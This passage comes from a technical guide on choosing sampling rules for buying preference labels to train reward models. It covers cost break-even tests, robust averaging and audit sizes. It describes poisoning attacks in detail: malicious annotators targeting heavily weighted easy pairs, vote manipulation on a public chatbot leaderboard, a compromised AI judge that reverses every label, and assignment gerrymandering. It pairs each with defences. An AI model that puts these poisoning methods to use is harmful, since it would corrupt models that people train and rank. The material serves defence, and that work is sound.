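where $\pi$ is the probability with which the learner queried the pair. Each easy label counts 20 times and each hard label once. The 800 easy labels then have a total weight of 16,000, the right proportion to the 4,000 hard ones. The correction is exact on average because the learner sets the probabilities itself, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out.

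Even without an attacker, the large weights make the result less stable. If every label were equally noisy, the 4,800 weighted labels would estimate an average over the pool only as precisely as about 1,200 random ones. Much less precision is lost when honest annotators nearly always agree on the easy pairs. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every query probability is at least $\pi_{\min}$, the method needs at most about $2/\pi_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as random sampling. With a minimum of 0.05, that limit is 800 times as many labels, which is too weak a guarantee to reassure a buyer.

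An attacker who knows the query probabilities can exploit the weights. Forty false labels are 0.8% of the 4,800, but they carry 4% of the total weight if they all fall on easy pairs. The training loss makes this worse by giving surprising labels more influence. A false label on a pair with a predicted gap of 3 has about 38 times as much influence on the model as a label on a near-tie that the learner was certain to query.

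Raising the minimum probability reduces the danger. At 0.2, an easy label counts five times and the 40 false labels carry 1% of the weight. However, the buyer pays for 7,200 labels instead of 4,800.

Capping the weights requires no extra labels. With a cap of five, the false labels have 2.5% of the total weight, but the easy pairs have only half instead of 80%, so some of the bias returns. The cap also has to be low enough to have an effect. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) describes clipping probabilities at 0.05 as common practice, which would still let a label count 20 times. Whatever the cap, the buyer should fix each weight before the label arrives, as Ni and Lai do with their uncertainty weights, so that an annotator's answer can't affect its own weight.

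A robust average limits the effect of a few extreme values. For example, the buyer can split the labels into 100 random groups, calculate the weighted average in each, and take the median. Forty false labels can spoil at most 40 groups, so at least 60 contain none. Chen and colleagues use a more refined robust average, the Catoni estimator, to compare candidate models. These methods suit a buyer who wants to estimate a few quantities, such as error rates, but applying them to every parameter of a neural network would be much harder.

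Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose setting the query probabilities in a way that limits the harm from large weights. Their learner keeps a list of candidate models and calculates the most that any two of them could differ in loss on the next item, whatever its label. It uses that difference as the query probability. If the losses can differ by at most 0.05, the label gets a weight of 20, and the weighted difference is at most 1. No label, honest or false, can therefore add more than 1 to one candidate's lead over another. A buyer could approximate this with several reward models. However, the learner permanently discards candidates that fall too far behind, so, like RobustCAL, it is vulnerable to early false labels.

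A neural network may be better trained without the importance weights. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that correcting the bias improved simple models such as linear regression, but was useless or even harmful for deep networks. A large network can fit unusual items without changing its predictions elsewhere, and the bias towards informative items seemed to help it generalise. A buyer who fine-tunes a whole language model can therefore keep the minimum query probability, which maintains the supply of honest labels, and train on all the labels at equal weight. The weights are still useful for estimating the model's accuracy over the pool, if the buyer uses labels held out from training.

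## Choosing a sampling rule: four worked cases

Random shares, repeated labels and audits all cost money, so a buyer should check that they don't use up the saving from active selection.

### The break-even test

Suppose random sampling needs $n$ labels, so active selection needs $n/s$ pairs. If the buyer pays $k$ people to label each pair, and adds an audit sample equal to a fraction $a$ of that order, the total is $k(1+a)n/s$ labels. Active selection is still cheaper only while

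$$k(1+a) < s$$

With one label per pair and a 5% audit, the left side is 1.05, so most of the savings remain. Two labels per pair raise it to 2.1, which cancels the saving factor of 1.5 that Melo and colleagues measured on Reddit summaries. Three labels per pair cancel any saving factor below 3. With their factor of 3.1 on news summaries, some savings remain only if the audit stays below about 3% of the order.

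The test should count only the defences that active selection needs and random sampling doesn't. A buyer who would order three labels per pair under either rule can leave $k$ out. The test is also a little harsh on active selection, because repeated labels make the answers more accurate. In Ahadi and colleagues' simulations with milder errors, active selection did better with majority votes than with single labels on three of five datasets. On the spam data, it did so with about 16 items per round instead of 258.

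Computing costs matter when labels are cheap. If it costs $g$ to select a pair and $c$ to buy a label, the condition becomes

$$k(1+a) + \frac{g}{c} < s$$

Active selection added about 172 seconds of GPU time per cycle in tests by Oh and colleagues. At $3 per GPU-hour and 64 labels per cycle, that is about 0.2 cents per label. This adds about 0.02 to the left side when a label costs 10 cents, but about 2.2 when a label from an AI judge costs 0.1 cents.

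The prices in the four cases are illustrative. The first two cases assume a saving factor of 1.5 and reuse the earlier example pool, in which a quarter of the pairs are near-ties and every pair bears on the same preference. That pool exaggerates the danger from partisans, so the thresholds below are cautious.

### Case 1: twenty vetted specialists and 1,000 costly labels

Each specialist gives 50 labels at $40 per label, so one dishonest specialist supplies 5% of the order. The buyer sets aside 100 labels for an audit and trains on the other 900.

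| Rule | What 900 labels are worth, in random labels | Share at which partisans reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 38% |
| Stratified | About 900 | About 38% |
| Mixed, 30% random | 1,215 | 20% |
| Active, near-ties only | 1,350 | 9% |

The mixed rule is the best choice here. It is worth 315 more labels than random sampling, or $12,600. Active selection alone would be worth another 135 labels, but two colluding specialists could reverse the preference with active selection alone, while the mixed rule can withstand three. The audit is 11% of the training order, so the left side of the test is 1.11, below the mixed rule's saving factor of 1.35.

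A larger malicious share changes the choice only if several specialists collude. If five of them report to the same corrupt manager, they supply 25% of the labels, and the buyer should use stratified sampling. A smaller budget changes the choice sooner. If the buyer orders 200 training labels and 100 audit labels, the total is 1.5 times the training order, which is above the threshold of 1.35.

No sampling rule stops a specialist who can choose tasks from targeting one topic with all 50 labels. The buyer therefore needs to assign tasks to annotators at random and apply the cap per annotator described earlier.

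Random assignment also protects against a coordinator who manipulates who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a coordinator who does this using people's past answers, while everyone answers honestly and keeps the same workload. In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot responses. The trained model flagged 15.64% of new responses as unsafe when assignments ignored past answers, and 72.37% when the coordinator steered assignments towards "unsafe" answers. In a second split of the same data, the figure rose only from 0% to 5.02%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

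An audit that only counts labels per person would miss this. On a separate set of video ratings, Liu and colleagues reduced the effect by making some assignments with a rule that ignored past ratings. A buyer who wants to send hard pairs to the most accurate specialists could assign part of the order this way.

A low saving factor is most likely to reverse the choice. An order of 1,000 labels is too small for a pilot, so the buyer should estimate the factor by replaying an existing dataset from a similar field. If the factor is below about 1.15, the audit alone would cancel the mixed rule's saving, and stratified sampling is the better choice.

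### Case 2: an open crowd and 20,000 cheap labels

In this case a label costs 20 cents, and the buyer suspects that 5% of the labels are malicious. Since that figure is a guess, the rule should also be safe if 10% are malicious. The table shows how many labels the buyer would need to order under each rule to match 20,000 random labels. It leaves out the audit, which is the same under every rule.

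| Rule | Labels | Cost | Share at which partisans reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified | 20,000 | $4,000 | 38% |
| Mixed, half random | 16,000 | $3,200 | 27% |
| Active, one label per pair | 13,300 | $2,670 | 9% |
| Active, three labels per pair | 40,000 | $8,000 | 9% |

Tripling the labels makes active selection twice as expensive as random sampling and doesn't raise the threshold. If partisans have already pushed the chance of a correct answer below one half, a majority of three is more likely to be wrong than a single label. The repeated labels don't expose the partisans either. On a near-tie with $p = 0.55$, two honest annotators agree only 50.5% of the time, so a partisan's disagreements look normal.

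Crowd workers may also get their answers from the same chatbot, in which case three labels represent only one opinion. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and giving explicit instructions. According to the earlier work it cites, these can reduce AI-assisted answers but not eliminate them.

Stratified sampling with one label per pair is the best choice. The mixed rule is also reasonably safe, but it saves only $800, which is probably less than it would cost to have an engineer build and test the selection loop.

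The choice in this case depends on the budget. With 200,000 labels the mixed rule would save $8,000 and become worthwhile, and at $5 a label it would save $20,000 on the original order. Lowering the malicious share to 1% would make active selection safe enough, but it could save at most $1,330. Raising the share to 20% would leave stratified sampling below its threshold, but if the malicious annotators were reversers, 20,000 labels would be worth only about 7,200 clean ones, and the buyer would do better to find another crowd.

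If workers can pick their tasks, the 5%, or 1,000 false labels, could fill a topic's quota of 200 five times over. Random assignment and a cap on labels per worker are then essential under any sampling rule.

### Case 3: a public site where voters can keep trying

Suppose a site compares 50 chatbots and collects 100,000 honest votes. An attacker wants to promote one chatbot and has enough accounts to cast 2,000 more votes. If the site draws chatbots evenly, the target appears in 4% of comparisons and gets 4,000 honest votes. The table shows what fraction of the votes on the target would be false. In the last column, the site makes visitors vote before they can see another comparison.

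| How often the target appears | Comparisons the attacker must view to cast 2,000 votes on it | False share with free retries | False share if every view requires a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (random or stratified) | 50,000 | 33% | 2% |
| 20% (active, favoured) | 10,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1% (active, neglected) | 200,000 | 67% | 2% |

As with topics, a chatbot that active selection neglects is most at risk, because it has few honest votes to offset the false ones. Under a half-and-half mixture, 14% of the favoured chatbot's votes are false, compared with 44% of the neglected one's. Making visitors vote protects the site better than any of these rules.

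The best choice is stratified sampling in which every chatbot appears equally often, together with compulsory voting. Votes cost the site nothing, so active selection saves only time, for example in rating a new chatbot. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 policy of the site once called Chatbot Arena, describes a compromise in which public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones may be shown more often. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but this doesn't correct for false votes.

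Targeting matters most here. Under random sampling, cutting the attacker's votes to 200 or raising the honest votes to a million would lower the false share from 33% to about 5%. Stopping retries would lower it to 2%, and the site can do that itself.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting how many comparisons a visitor can view without voting. But an attacker can also promote a target model by voting on comparisons that don't include it. In the paper's simulations on about 100,000 real votes, the attacker always voted for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model when it didn't. Moving a model up two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so an attacker with a fixed number of votes has less effect on a larger site.

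Filters catch only the simpler attacks. Min and colleagues simulated suspending any account that gave the same answer 100 times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from attackers who abstained whenever their target was absent, but attackers can evade the rule by voting at random in those comparisons. Min and colleagues also discarded every vote for a chatbot whose past record gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, but attackers who rigged every comparison still raised their target by six or seven places.

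An attacker on a site with open prompts may be able to change the rankings without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved a model that did unusually well in Hungarian from 33rd place to 18th by adding copies of real Hungarian comparisons. They suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight, but if prompts were grouped by language, a few votes in a rare language would count as much as thousands in English. Weighting each language by its expected share of ordinary use seems safer.

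If the site verified its voters and assigned their comparisons, this case would resemble the second one, and showing new chatbots more often would be reasonable.

### Case 4: one AI judge labels everything

Suppose an AI judge supplies 20,000 labels at a tenth of a cent each, or $20 in total. Active selection fails the break-even test even if the judge is honest, because the computing cost brings the left side to about 3.2. Random sampling is therefore cheaper, with stratification if the buyer needs to cover particular topics.

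If an attacker controls the judge, the malicious share is effectively 100%. With a judge that reverses every label, the model learns to prefer the worse response in every pair, whether the pairs come from random, stratified, active or mixed selection. Doubling the budget adds false labels in the same proportion, and asking the judge about each pair three times returns the same false label each time.

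The attacker may instead make the judge give false labels on only one topic. If that topic is 1% of the pool, the malicious share is 1% overall but 100% on that topic. Random sampling collects fewer false labels there than a rule that favours the topic, but every label it collects there is still false.

The buyer needs labels from another source. Four hundred labels from trusted people at $2 each cost $800, forty times as much as the judge's whole order. They would expose a reversed judge, because its agreement with those people would be 30% instead of 70%. A second judge from another developer also helps, if people settle the disagreements between the two judges.

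A method that learns which judges to trust can't replace this check. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one that can reverse the answers of a judge who consistently opposes the others. The method assumes that most of the feedback is reliable, and it can learn the opposite of the intended reward if hostile judges are in the majority, as three judges built on the same compromised model would be.

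The buyer should also read the trained model's responses. In the collapse that Oh and colleagues describe, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. The win rate did not reveal the collapse, but checking the length of a few responses would have revealed it early.

Active selection would be worth trying if the independent labels supported the judge and selection became much cheaper, although it would save little because the judge is already so cheap.

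### What 400 audit pairs can detect

When agreement with trusted annotators is near 70%, an audit sample of 400 pairs measures it to within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{400}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

at 95% confidence. A fall from 70% to 60% would be obvious. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs.

The audit is less sensitive to the malicious share. If honest labels match the trusted ones with probability $A$, a share $m$ of reversers lowers agreement by $m(2A-1)$. When honest agreement is 70%, a malicious share of 5% lowers it by only 2 points, and it takes a share of about 11% to exceed the margin. On pairs where honest agreement is 90%, the margin shrinks to 2.9 points, and a share of about 4% is enough to exceed it. The buyer should therefore report clear and contested pairs separately, and add clear ones if the random sample contains too few.

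*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that pairs of crowd workers labelling TikTok content for hate speech agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear ones. An expert then relabelled a stratified sample of 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. With only 120 items, the 88.3% figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

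A random audit of 400 pairs can easily miss an attack on a few items. A topic that makes up 1% of the pool contributes about four of those pairs, so even if the model gets all four wrong, overall agreement falls by at most a point. A random sample of 400 votes would probably also miss the 0.003% of votes that decided first place in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, because it has only about a one in eighty chance of including any of them. A buyer who worries about drug doses therefore needs a separate audit of pairs on that topic.

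Spreading the audit over six deliveries leaves about 67 pairs in each, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The buyer should pool the results across deliveries and rely on cheaper indicators between them.

### When to switch to random sampling

Some warning signs, such as low agreement, point to bad annotators rather than a bad sampling rule. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight paid crowd workers labelled each Reddit post, and agreement in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, against an expected 0.7975. Several prolific workers were labelling without reading, although they had approval rates of at least 98% on the platform. After their removal and some relabelling, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Part of that rise was probably automatic, because removing people who disagree raises agreement even if they are right.

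*SLVMEval* (2026), which collected judgements of generated videos, used three signs to identify bad workers: very fast answers, repeated disagreement on easy items, and accuracy of 20% or less on tasks where most workers reached about 80%. People reviewed the workers who showed several of these signs, and the project excluded 227. Switching to random sampling would not have helped, because it leaves a bad worker's share of the labels unchanged.

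Inconsistency alone is weak evidence of malice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A buyer who automatically removes such annotators may exclude honest people with unsettled views. It is safer to pause their work and check their answers on clear pairs.

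The buyer should switch to random sampling when the trouble follows the selection rule:

- **Agreement falls only on actively selected pairs.** If two people label 300 active and 300 random pairs in each delivery, a fall of more than about 7 points between deliveries is unlikely to be chance. The buyer should compare pairs with similar predicted preference rates, because agreement also falls when the rule moves on to harder pairs.
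- **One topic keeps filling the queue.** A topic may deserve many queries at first, but the model's uncertainty about it should fall as labels arrive. If it doesn't, someone may have planted items there.
- **The audit score drops after an active delivery.** A fall of more than 4.5 points on the 400 pairs is reason enough to stop, even before the buyer knows the cause.
- **The saving disappears.** If a new comparison puts $s$ below the left side of the break-even test, active selection adds exposure without saving anything.

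After switching, the buyer should draw the next delivery at random and stop using the old model's rankings, because false labels may have shaped them. If a model trained from scratch on trusted and random labels scores clearly better on the audit sample than one trained on all the labels, the buyer should keep the suspect deliveries out of the training data. If the two score about the same, the buyer can resume active selection with a larger random share.

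### Why the first rounds should be random and trusted

A buyer who plans to use active or mixed selection should start with random pairs and trusted annotators, because false labels in the first batch can misdirect every later query. The random pairs also give the buyer a baseline for normal agreement, which is needed to recognise a fall.

Starting this way gives up little of the saving. In Zhao and Jun's preference experiments, the most-uncertain rule lagged at the beginning anyway, probably because a model trained on few labels estimates uncertainty poorly. In the first case, the 270 random labels would come first. If the buyer can't yet vouch for any one specialist, all twenty should label equal shares of that batch, about 5% each.

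Starting with trusted labels is a relatively larger expense when the crowd is cheap. Five hundred trusted labels at $2 each would add $1,000 to an order that otherwise costs $3,200 under the mixed rule, and the rule saves only $800. On an order ten times the size, the rule would save $8,000, and the same 500 labels would use up only an eighth of that.

A buyer could also use D-optimality to choose the first few batches, provided that outsiders can't add items to the pool, and still have trusted people give the labels. D-optimality did well early in Zhao and Jun's experiments. It chose pairs there from their features alone, so false labels could not have influenced its choices.
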